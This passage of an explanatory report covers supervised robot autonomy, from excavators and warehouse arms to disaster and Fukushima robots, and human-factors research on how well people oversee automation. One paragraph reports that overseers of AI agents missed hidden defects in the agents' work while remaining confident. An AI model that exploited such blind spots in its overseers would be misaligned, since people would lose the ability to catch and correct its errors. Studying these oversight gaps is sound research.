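Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots, tested a related method on physical tasks in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A robot attempts a task while an expert occasionally takes over by teleoperation to correct it, and the team records whether each attempt succeeded. A second model learns from these records to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The team uses these predictions to label each action by whether it moved the task closer to completion than expected. They then retrain the robot's model with these labels and instruct it to produce the kind of action labeled as better.

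On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the robots' hourly output and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Human corrections were only one source of these gains. The robots also learned from their own successes and failures, and they started from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even after the improvement, they failed half as often as before. But the results show that experience on the job can make a robot considerably more reliable at a varied task, including one that involves soft materials. That is evidence against the idea that a robot's need for help stays constant.

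The method improves the robot in batches, between periods of work. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this lets engineers test each new version independently before they release it. Batch updates also keep a heavy machine's behaviour from changing mid-shift, which is a considerable advantage. The survey recommends that evaluations report the human intervention rate and the number of safety incidents. These two figures would resolve much of the uncertainty about Bedrock.

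The idea that Bedrock's excavators improved in this way is partly inference. Sofman describes learning from skilled operators, which is imitation. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* promises capabilities that "improve continuously". A year of supervised digging would have given the company many chances to record recoveries, but neither account gives the number of corrections or their effect.

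As a robot improves, corrections become harder to collect. An excavator that needs help once an hour produces 1,000 corrections in 1,000 hours of work. If it needs help once in 100 hours, 1,000 corrections take 100,000 hours, or 1,000 hours from each of 100 machines. Bedrock has trained on tens of thousands of hours in the field. The 100 or more machines it plans to run would therefore bring in the data it needs for rarer problems as well as revenue. At a company with only a few robots, the intervention rate might stop falling well before it reaches zero.

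### Why earthmoving came early

Bulk digging is unusually repetitive. Eric Cylwik, Sundt's director of innovation, described it to ENR as much the same task "12 hours a day, seven days a week". Sofman told Robotics & Automation News in 2025 that construction sites were more structured than public roads, because they have defined work areas and clear objectives. The commercial motive is also strong, because an excavator can cost $500,000 or more, takes about five years to master, and often sits on remote sites where skilled operators don't want to spend months loading trucks.

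Excavation is still difficult to automate, because soils behave differently and every scoop changes the ground that the machine has to interpret next. Sofman also said it is difficult to instruct a machine with no operator, since a site manager may need to change the plan by voice, gesture or screen. Bulk digging came first mainly because small errors are easier to fix there than in other construction tasks.

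| Task | Main difficulty | Can a later action repair a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk digging | Changing soil and terrain | Usually, with another scoop |
| Trenching | Keeping to a set line, width and depth | Partly; a trench that is too deep needs refilling |
| Digging near pipes and cables | Locating what lies underground | Often not; a cut gas pipe is an emergency |
| Final grading | Reaching the exact level over a whole surface | Usually, at the cost of extra work |
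| Wiring, plastering and other indoor trades | Many different small tasks in tight rooms, much of it done by touch | Sometimes, but a slip can ruin finished work |

More digging practice alone will not solve some problems, such as detecting underground pipes and cables. The cameras and laser scanners on Bedrock's excavators register surfaces, and satellite positioning gives only the machine's own location, so none of them can detect a cable under half a metre of clay. The excavator depends on a map, and if the map is wrong, its confidence score may stay high until the bucket hits the cable. People can make the same mistake, but a crew that suspects a pipe can dig by hand.

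Indoor trades such as wiring and plastering raise the problem of touch that Goldberg and Brooks described, and they are less repetitive than excavation. An excavator may load trucks in the same way for months, while an electrician might do a dozen different jobs in one room. For years, the most successful machines on building sites have been small ones that repeat one task, although Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that this is starting to change.

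### A trench in Switzerland and a partnership at Caterpillar

A Swiss project has already gone beyond bulk digging. In June 2026, two months before Bedrock's announcement, the building company KIBAG started using an excavator with no operator, either in the cab or remote. The South Korean manufacturer Develon built the machine and developed its autonomous system with Gravis Robotics, a spin-off of the university ETH Zurich. MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* describes the job, a trench 300 metres long, six metres wide and three metres deep in a former quarry. Workers will fill it mainly with rock to keep the foot of a hill from slipping.

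The trench is about 5,400 cubic metres if its sides are vertical, roughly a ninth of what Bedrock's machines had moved in Phoenix by November 2025. Its shape is harder to dig, but the site is easy to work on because KIBAG owns the land and a technical supervisor oversees the excavator. According to MHW Magazine, the use of such machines in public spaces is not yet clearly regulated. The dealer said the project had taken two years to prepare, so contractors could not yet order such a machine at a month's notice.

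Caterpillar, the largest of these companies, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with FieldAI, which makes AI software for robots, to make its machines more autonomous, as Thibault (2026) reports in *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*. The partnership suggests where a major manufacturer is putting its effort, but it doesn't yet show how often its machines will need help.

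The three approaches could spread at different speeds. A kit lets a contractor automate an excavator it already owns, so O'Shei expects retrofits to outpace purpose-built machines for the rest of the decade. A manufacturer that builds autonomy into its standard models could reach every customer who replaces a machine. KIBAG alone replaces about 200 of its 2,000 machines each year, though at that rate its whole fleet would take about ten years to change over.

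### Does progress on digging carry over?

One objection is that an excavator has worked without an operator only on the most repetitive part of the job. Digging a trench beside a gas main, or finishing a slope to the exact level, might require a person at the controls for much longer. Construction Equipment's *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?* (2026) similarly expects the industry as a whole to automate gradually, with sites that still depend on people.

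In reply, Sofman cites his time at Waymo, where software developed in San Francisco worked well in other cities and on trucks as well as cars. Bedrock's own system also runs on excavators of very different sizes from several manufacturers. These are good reasons to expect progress to carry over from one site or machine to another. They are weaker reasons to expect it to carry over to another task, because a Waymo car in Phoenix does the same job as one in San Francisco.

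The theory behind DAgger supports the same conclusion. Its guarantee covers situations the robot met during training, and a new task brings new ones. Bedrock might reuse much of what its model has learned about soil and bucket movement, but it would still have to measure the error rate for trenches from scratch. Each new task could need its own period of close supervision, even if each period is shorter than the last. A building site might then have supervisors for decades, even if no single task needed them for more than a year or two.

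Gravis's trench shows that autonomous digging can go beyond bulk work, at least on private land with a supervisor. Dominic Jud, the company's chief technology officer, said it had built on its earlier work in pipeline construction, but that every project brought new challenges, such as the depth of the trench or the condition of the ground. Only part of what the company learns on one project seems to carry over to the next.

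Bedrock's next projects will test this more directly. Its new customer Haydon, an Arizona contractor, is using the system for earthmoving in Texas and plans to try it on trenches and with larger machines. Bedrock took 21 months to go from its first test of bulk digging on a real site to digging with no one in the cab. If trenching takes six months, most of the skill will have carried over, and the argument that supervision is temporary will apply well beyond moving dirt. If it takes another 21 months, contractors can expect to keep operators for the more varied work into the 2030s.

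## Why disaster teams keep a person in control

Responders, and many of the roboticists who work with them, want much more direct human control than warehouses or excavation companies do. Bedrock could practise one kind of digging for a year before it removed the operator from the cab, but a rescue team seldom works in the same building twice. The floors have moved, so the floor plan is wrong, and concrete and steel block radio signals. The job may also change from finding survivors to finding a gas leak while the robot is still on the stairs.

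Another reason is that a mistake can kill someone. The confidence threshold for acting alone therefore has to be so high that a robot in rubble would need a person's input on almost every decision, which is close to teleoperation.

### Three reasons for teleoperation

Ten years after the Fukushima nuclear accident, people still teleoperated most robots in search and rescue and in nuclear work. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) gives three reasons. The surroundings are highly unstructured and keep changing, as in a partly collapsed building. The work needs human abilities, such as talking to victims or judging from incomplete information whether someone is alive. And industries where accidents have grave consequences do not trust autonomous systems. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, operators drove the robots entirely by hand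 even though some had autonomous functions.

Better software can weaken the first reason and, to some extent, the second, although somebody still has to answer for sending a rescue crew into an unstable building. Distrust may last longer. A good track record would reduce it, but disasters are so rare that a rescue robot may wait months between real jobs, whereas operators can correct an excavator all day.

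Teleoperation also has serious problems. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, operators who sent robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center made mistakes because they were exhausted and could see little through the dust. At Fukushima, briefly trained plant workers in protective suits drove robots for hours while their radiation alarms went off.

### Murphy's experience of real deployments

Robin Murphy, a professor at Texas A&M University, has studied robots at mine accidents, floods, a volcanic eruption and Fukushima. In the real deployments presented in Murphy's *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, people teleoperated every robot. Some robots had autonomous functions, but the operators turned those functions off.

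Part of Murphy's explanation is that people besides the driver use the robot's cameras. Several people watch the screens at once, notice things nobody had asked about and make notes for the crew who will get the victim out. She rates two people as nine times as effective as one. A warehouse company saves money by having each person supervise more robots, but on her figures a rescue team might do better with extra people on a single robot.

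She also thinks emergencies always reduce the operator's capacity, through tiredness, worry or awkward protective clothing. The robot, the mission, the robot's workplace or the operator's workplace may also differ from normal. At Fukushima the robot was familiar, but the mission and both workplaces were new, and the operators had jet lag and went through a major aftershock. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the robot, mission and workplaces were all familiar, but the operators were tired, a little out of practice and worried about costs.

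Murphy concludes that an emergency is the worst time to try anything new. This helps explain why operators switch autonomy off. During an emergency, they have no attention to spare for watching an unpredictable function.

Floods in 2015 left 21 people missing along a five-mile stretch of the Blanco River in Texas, and volunteers with drones took so many detailed pictures that no one could easily examine them all. Image-recognition software, which seemed an obvious way to search such pictures, failed at Camp Creek Lake in February 2019, where the season and vegetation were different. Excavators face the same limit when they move from bulk digging to trenches.

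Murphy wants autonomy that is reliable, lets operators see what it is doing, and covers the whole task instead of just the easy part. She also wants it to indicate whether it will succeed, with expected rates of false alarms and misses. Current robots' confidence scores often don't meet that last requirement. Her slides are good evidence of what responders did up to 2019, but they don't compare teleoperation with autonomy on the same job, so they cannot show that operators were right to switch autonomy off.

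### A nuclear exercise in Germany

An exercise in Karlsruhe shows how hard it is to control robots entirely by hand. The Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), which the German nuclear industry founded in 1977, keeps a team and a fleet of robots ready for nuclear accidents. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes five days of training in which the researchers took part as operators. People operated every robot remotely, and the equipment had no AI or autonomous functions.

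In the main mission, an operator drove a tracked robot called Telemax to a mock-up of a contaminated room. The operator opened the door by hooking a wire loop over the handle and reversing the robot while moving its arm, then drove up a steep ramp at the threshold. The room contained a pretend radioactive object the size of an AA battery. The operator had to find it, take the lid off a shielded container, put the object in, replace the lid and drive out. A second operator followed with a small camera robot to provide an outside view.

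Three trainee operators each carried out the mission, taking about 65 minutes on average. Two needed extra help from a team member who was standing near the robot as a safety spotter and had to talk them through getting it out. In a real accident, radiation could make it impossible for anyone to stand there.

As the operators tired, they made many unnecessary movements. The researchers blame having to interpret narrow and sometimes delayed camera images while controlling a six-jointed arm by hand. Better cameras and maps would help operators understand the scene, but not control the arm. The evidence is limited to three people and informal notes, with no autonomous robot for comparison, but it is enough to show that keeping a person in control is not automatically the safe choice.

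KHG's professional operators told the researchers they would accept autonomy if it were introduced gradually and a person stayed involved. The researchers suggest starting with help on demand, such as assisted driving through a hazardous area, and keeping manual control for fine movements and unexpected failures.

### When the radio link fails

Teleoperation works only while the operator has a link to the robot, so KHG puts a lot of effort into maintaining it. Some of its robots trail a cable, a heavy tracked robot can carry a radio relay into a building, and a truck carries a 34-metre mast for outdoor work. None of these can guarantee a signal behind several floors of collapsed concrete.

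When the signal drops, responders lose control of the robot, whether or not they wanted it to act autonomously. Suppose a robot is moving at 0.4 metres per second, the top speed of the one in Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's experiments, when it loses contact for 30 seconds. If it carries on with its last command, it travels 12 metres with nobody steering. If it stops, it may block the only passage for the next robot. If it turns back towards the last place where it had a signal, it has to find its own way and avoid drops on the route. Turning back is often the most attractive option, but it takes considerable autonomy, so even a team that would never let a robot choose its own mission may still need one that can return on its own.

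The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US defence department's research agency ran until 2015, tested robots under unreliable communications. The robots had to do jobs that would have been useful at Fukushima, such as opening a door and turning a valve. While the robots were indoors, the organisers deliberately interrupted the fast data link for up to 30 seconds at a time. An operator who needed continuous video could do little during these gaps, so teams had an incentive to send short instructions that the robot could carry out by itself. Chiou and colleagues list the contest among several field studies that showed a need for robots to assist their operators actively.

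In the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, each team sent robots into an unfamiliar underground course for an hour to look for objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies of survivors. A team scored by identifying an object and reporting its position to within five metres. Only one person on each team, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the run of the University of Colorado team, which came third with two four-legged and two wheeled robots.

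The robots chose their own routes, shared maps and kept out of each other's way. The wheeled robots could drop radio beacons to extend the network. A robot that explored beyond the network's range kept working and later returned to deliver its findings. No one ever had to step in to correct a route-planning failure.

After the launches, the supervisor intervened only five times, each time by teleoperation, for a total of 18 minutes. A rate of five interventions per hour therefore understates the supervisor's work, because one intervention lasted ten minutes. During that one, the supervisor steered a robot through fog that its software could not plan a path through, which led to six finds. In another, the supervisor steered a robot into a narrow cave passage, which led to two more.

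| Objects in the course | Number |
|---|---|
| Found and correctly placed by the robots | 11 |
| Found by the robots, position corrected by the supervisor | 2 |
| Missed by the software, spotted by the supervisor in video | 5 |
| Reported in the wrong place | 1 |
| Passed by a robot but never reported | 6 |
| Never reached | 15 |

The supervisor thus contributed directly to seven of the 18 successful reports, and had steered robots into the areas that eight came from. But the supervisor also received data on three of the six unreported objects and was too busy to notice them. The other three objects were in places with no connection. One of the five interventions, an attempt to walk a robot down some stairs, failed because of a poor connection. By then one robot had broken down, and at about the same time another slipped on wet-looking rock and fell, leaving two for the last 20 minutes.

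This is strong evidence that robots could explore unfamiliar tunnels with little help as early as 2021. It is weaker evidence about rescue, because the teams knew in advance which kinds of object to look for, and missing a backpack put nobody at risk. With 22 of the 40 objects unscored, a real rescue team could not have declared the tunnels clear.

DARPA's Triage Challenge, which began in 2023, is also a contest, with staged casualties, but its robots assess people rather than find things. Drones and ground robots examine casualties from a distance, and software looks for signs of injury so that medics can decide whom to treat first. Leaving treatment decisions to the medics is closer to the division of labour that Murphy describes.

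### Who may change the level of control

Both the exercise and the tunnel contest suggest that the right amount of autonomy changes during a mission. In variable autonomy, control can pass back and forth between the person and the robot during the work, and either a person or an automated system has to decide when to switch.

Chiou and colleagues tested a robot with two levels of autonomy. The operator could drive it with a joypad, or click a destination on a map and let the robot drive there. The researchers compared a system in which only the operator could switch levels, by pressing a button, with one in which a program could switch them too.

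The program watched for lack of progress. A route planner with an idealised map calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the program subtracted the actual speed. Brief pauses are normal, so it smoothed this error over time:

*new average* = 0.06 × *latest error* + 0.94 × *old average*

An average error of about 0.07 metres per second counted as large and triggered a switch. The researchers chose these numbers by replaying earlier runs and finding the values that best matched when people had switched. The highest possible error was 0.1. If a robot that had been doing well suddenly stopped, its average would reach 0.027 after five readings and pass 0.07 after about 20. The program left the controls alone if the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably backing out of a tight spot.

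In the first test, 16 people each operated a simulated robot. Sensor noise hampered the autonomous driving in some places, and a puzzle distracted the operator in others. Participants finished in an average of 374 seconds when both the operator and the robot could switch between manual and autonomous driving, compared with 419 seconds when only the operator could. But they had done the operator-only version seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

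In the second test, 12 people each tried three arrangements, in varying order, with a real robot in a university building. They searched offices for hazard signs and victims, with a toy meerkat representing a living person and a teddy bear a dead one. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

| | Teleoperation only | Operator could switch | Operator and program could switch |
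|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 366 seconds | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per run | none | 9.1 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the program |

Letting the operator switch control between themselves and the robot clearly beat teleoperation. When both the operator and the program could switch control, the time did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers attribute this to a "conflict for control". When some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the program detected no progress towards the goal and handed the driving to the robot. The participants then took it back, sometimes repeatedly.

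A program that measures only a robot's progress cannot tell whether the operator is neglecting the robot or has found something interesting. The second case matters most in a disaster, because new facts change the mission. The operator and robot can also disagree about whether a route is safe. Feng and colleagues point out that the operator judges terrain from delayed, incomplete pictures, while the robot uses sensors on the spot. They propose measuring how often the two agree, especially in borderline cases.

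These results favour letting the operator decide when to switch control, as responders would prefer. But an operator who has lost contact with the robot cannot make the switch. Chiou and colleagues mention lost communication as a reason to let the program switch, though they did not test that case. A sensible compromise would let the program take over only when contact fails or the operator has stopped giving commands, and require it to return control on request.

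### Blending a person's commands with the robot's

Shared control avoids abrupt switches. It might suit the hardest part of the Karlsruhe exercise, in which operators had to guide an arm to a small object using a camera view. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) tested a new form of shared control at Amazon in a warehouse task.

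The operator moves the arm with a game controller while an eye tracker records where they look on the screen. The software starts by treating six objects as equally likely targets. It raises an object's probability when the operator looks at it or moves the arm towards it. It then calculates entropy, a measure of uncertainty, scaled so that 1 means all six objects are equally likely and 0 means the software is certain which one is the target.

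Entropy sets the balance between person and robot. With the settings in the study, and leaving aside obstacles and limits on speed, the arm aims for

*H* × *the operator's commanded position* + (1 − *H*) × *the average position of the objects, weighted by probability*,

where *H* is the entropy. At the start *H* is 1 and the operator has full control. If one object reaches 90% and the others have 2% each, *H* falls to about 0.27, so the robot's estimate carries 73% of the weight. If the operator then looks at something else, *H* rises and control flows back.

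When two objects are equally likely and the rest are ruled out, the formula gives an *H* of 0.39. The robot then has most of the control although it has not identified which object the operator wants, and its estimate is the point halfway between the two. That is harmless in a plastic tote, where the next glance will probably show which object is wanted, but in rubble there might be a broken pipe at that point.

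Twenty people used this method and two others to pick items from a tote. One comparison method weighted its help by the distance to each object. The other left the operator in full control until the arm came near a target already stored in the software, which then finished the movement.

| Average per item | Gaze and motion | Help near a known target | Help weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
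| Time | 4.4 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 24.7 seconds |
| Distance the arm travelled | 0.47 metres | 0.84 metres | 2.37 metres |
| Joystick input (total movement) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The new method was fastest even though one of the other methods was given the target from the start, probably because the new method began helping earlier. It reached 90% confidence in 2.6 seconds on average. People felt about as much in control with the new method as with the second (5.7 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale), although the robot contributed far more with the new one. This matters for responders who fear losing control, because it suggests that help that follows the operator's intention need not feel like interference.

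The study did not compare the method with plain teleoperation, in which a person drives the arm entirely by hand, so it does not show how much time the method saves. It also did not test motion without gaze, so the value of the eye tracker is unclear. For disaster work, the main obstacle is the list of six known objects, because a person searching rubble often does not know what they are looking for until they see it. On a delayed video link, their eyes would also follow a scene that had already changed.

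### Fukushima Daiichi in 2025 and 2026

The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), still relies on remote control for the most delicate clean-up work, even though the emergency is over and it has years to plan. Three of the plant's reactors hold 880 tons of melted fuel and other debris, according to Ida (2026) in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*.

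In the first trial removal of debris, at Unit 2 in 2024, workers had to stop on the first day because someone had put the pipes that push the device into the reactor in the wrong order. They restarted on 10 September, but pictures from a camera on the device did not reach the control room properly. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), they replaced the camera and resumed on 28 October, and the device touched the debris two days later. A more autonomous device would not have prevented the first delay, which was a human error. The second delay came from a weakness of remote control, which is that work has to stop when the operator cannot see.

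Underwater machines did simpler jobs in late 2025. Small submersible robots cleaned the bottom of a pit at Unit 2 in October, and a remotely operated vehicle cleared sheet-like debris in November, according to ANS's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026).

Unit 3 was harder to enter. TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) explains that the water level inside has stayed high and the only usable opening is about 14 centimetres wide, so machines that had worked at the other reactors were no use. In March 2026 the company sent in drones measuring 13 by 12 centimetres and weighing 95 grams. The first two flew for about eight minutes each, according to World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor*.

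Newsday describes remote-controlled drones that flew one at a time around the wreckage of Fukushima Daiichi's third reactor. The early flights tested how far the radio would reach inside the steel and concrete, DroneXL (2026) reports. Finding out where the link fails before going deeper is a cautious way to deal with uncertain communications. Specialists used pictures from 21 flights to build a three-dimensional map. It revealed a hole up to three metres across in the bottom of the reactor vessel, according to Коммерсантъ's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). TEPCO plans to remove debris through the hole.

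On 2 October 2026 TEPCO began inserting a 22-metre robotic arm into Unit 2. Over about six months, the arm is to cut away rails and cables with water jets and collect images and measurements, Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports. People operate it from a remote operations centre, TEPCO (2026) states. They probably keep control because each of these jobs is new and a dropped tool or stuck arm could block the way for years. Time pressure cannot be the main reason, because nobody is trapped inside and the work is not urgent.

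The scale of the work at Fukushima is now a reason to give robots more autonomy. TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams of debris in two rounds, roughly a billionth of the total. These were samples for analysis, so they reveal little about how fast a full removal could go, but finishing the job will require removing much more at a time. The Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium on autonomous, AI-controlled robots by the end of 2026, according to the South Korean report *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026). Candidates include survey drones, data-gathering robots and arms that cut and remove pipes. Large-scale removal at Unit 3 is due to begin in 2037, so the consortium has about a decade to show through surveys and pipe-cutting that a robot can be trusted near the fuel.

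## The objection that people supervise machines badly

Disaster teams keep a person in control because they don't trust the robot. But research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, gives reasons to doubt the person too. People who watch automation tend to stop paying attention, lose track of what the machine is doing and lose the skill to do its work themselves. A supervisor might therefore not provide the protection they appear to.

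The objection applies mainly to supervisors who must notice when a moving robot is doing the wrong thing, and less to those who answer questions from a robot that has stopped to ask.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial process plants. She describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators check that the automation works and take over when it doesn't.

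Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, but after a long period of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. The need to take over also arises when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for that.

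Checking the automation is no easier. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person could, the person can't verify them as they happen. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

As automation improves, people step in less often and get less practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful systems might need the most investment in training. She also mentioned a concern that later recruits would lack the skills of the first supervisors of automated plants, who had been manual operators. Excavation companies could face the same problem, because someone who has only watched an excavator dig couldn't take over on a difficult trench.

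### Losing track, losing attention and trusting too much

Bainbridge's paper relies mainly on reasoning and examples, but later experiments measured several of the effects she described. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who watch automation without controlling it lose awareness and skill. Researchers tested it by pooling 18 experiments on tasks such as process control and flying, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means results always improved with more automation and −1 means they always got worse.

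| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped during routine operation but hurt when the automation failed. In one of the experiments, an expert system helped people with a navigation task. When it failed, participants took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with poor awareness of the situation. In another experiment, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, more automation in a simulated robot arm task improved routine performance and reduced workload, but awareness fell.

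The harm after a breakdown was greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90. That figure comes from only two experiments, but it is worrying for supervised autonomy, in which robots choose most of their own actions.

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of experiments was reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

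Attention can decline even in a supervisor who has lost no skill. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 studies of people keeping watch, concludes that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Earlier findings on partly automated cars are mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), although some studies recorded many more glances away from the road. A driver at least has a changing view, while the supervisor of a reliable robot may see nothing unusual for days.

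Overtrust is a separate problem, because an alert, well-informed person can still decide not to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people who oversaw AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Some of the agents' work contained defects that produced no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the outcome of the previous round didn't correct their confidence. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task. A supervisor who sees an excavator digging smoothly in the wrong place could make the same mistake, although the agents in the study were not robots.

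### How people supervise a robot in a tunnel

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, examined when people step in and whether it helps. They asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run of each tunnel, with a failure built in. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

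| | Novice | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they intervened | Earliest | Later, closer to the failure | Later, closer to the failure |
| Area explored, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot standing still beside a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot time to recover and then directed it away. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. The novices helped little on average, yet they were about as confident as the experienced group. An employer who asks new supervisors how well they are doing could therefore be misled.

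These differences are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The experienced group had only five people, and only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable confidence ratings. The main tests also treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them.

The third tunnel is the most relevant to the difference between answering and noticing. In the other three, the robot got stuck, and it generally did better with human help than alone. In the third, it kept moving, but at an intersection it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot covered more ground without human help than with it.

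That fits the view that people are worse at spotting a wrong turn than at helping a stuck robot, but one tunnel can't prove it. The wrong turn came near the end of the run, and anyone who had already intervened never saw it.

### Why answering a picking robot is easier

Little of Bainbridge's argument applies to a crew chief who clicks on a parcel. Recognising a parcel is an everyday skill that doesn't fade between calls. The picture usually shows everything the crew chief needs, so there is no need to find out what happened earlier. The arm stands still while the crew chief decides, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for a parcel arm.

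Frequent questions also keep people in practice. As robots improve, they ask for help less often, and the remaining questions are likely to be unusual. A crew chief who sees a burst box once a month may have forgotten what to do about it. Better robots could therefore lead to worse answers, although far fewer would be needed.

Supervisors can overtrust these robots too. A crew chief who has correctly clicked "Empty" on 200 totes may click it on the next one without looking properly. The camera check after each pick can catch only the mistakes that leave something visibly wrong.

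Driverless taxis show the same division of labour on a larger scale. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), one company told US lawmakers that its remote operators advise a car only when it sends a request, and do not "control, steer, or drive". The paper also describes incidents in which emergency workers had to get remote help for a stopped car or disable its self-driving system. Answering a request is easy only while the machine can wait safely. If an excavator stops across the only access road, its supervisor has little time to think.

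Narrow questions also limit a supervisor's ability to adapt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists too often treat human variability as a fault to remove, even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt. In the 2021 tunnel contest, for example, a supervisor who could only answer yes or no could not have steered a robot through the fog. A good design for unstructured work lets a person answer common problems quickly and do something unexpected when needed.

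### Better requests and better screens

The obvious remedy is to have the robot ask for help instead of leaving the person to spot trouble. Most participants in the expertise study preferred this, especially novices, and 25 of the 27 said they would help if the robot asked. The Spot experiment measured performance, and learned requests led to useful interventions more often than fixed rules did. Jiang and colleagues also tested that system with simulated novices and experts, and report that it supported novices better without making experts perform worse.

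Even a fixed rule can alert supervisors to a problem they would otherwise have to notice themselves, so they only have to respond. Spot's alert, which triggers when the robot covers no new ground, should have caught the wrong turn in the third tunnel, which most participants missed. It would not catch a robot that explores new ground but walks past a survivor.

The way a person answers a robot's request also matters. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people helped automated vehicles past road works, with up to four requests waiting at once. Participants could plan a path, guide the trajectory or place waypoints, and they resolved the fewest requests when they guided the trajectory. A company that counts only how often its robots ask for help would miss this difference.

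A person who has just received a call also needs to understand the situation. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that a remote operator's first step is to assess the situation. A screen could therefore first show where the robot is, what it was trying to do and what changed, and then offer the choices. This is sensible, but it is based on expert opinion, not a measured gain in speed or accuracy.

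The evidence for sharing a display is better. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested eight pairs of operators. Pairs who sat together and shared a display had the fewest collisions, answered 91% of questions about the situation correctly, and finished in 293 seconds on average, compared with 352 seconds for pairs who shared a display from different places and 385 seconds for pairs who sat together with separate displays. All the operators were teleoperating, so they were already in the loop. The result supports Murphy's case for putting two people on a rescue robot more than it supports any particular screen for a warehouse.

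### Attempts to make people better at watching

Remedies meant to help people watch a moving robot have weaker support. One is to alert them through another sense. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. A vest indicated the direction of each hazard by where it vibrated on the body. Adding the vest to the screens raised participants' ratings of their own awareness from 21.3 to 25.5 for the car and from 16.0 to 21.5 for the drone. Their workload did not change significantly.

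However, the experiment did not test whether a vest keeps people alert. A sound announced the hazards about ten seconds into each run, so nobody had to watch through a long quiet period. Participants also reported how many hazards they had noticed and where, but the main analysis used their self-ratings. This is a serious weakness given the results on overtrust, because Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the rating scale reflects confidence more closely than accurate knowledge.

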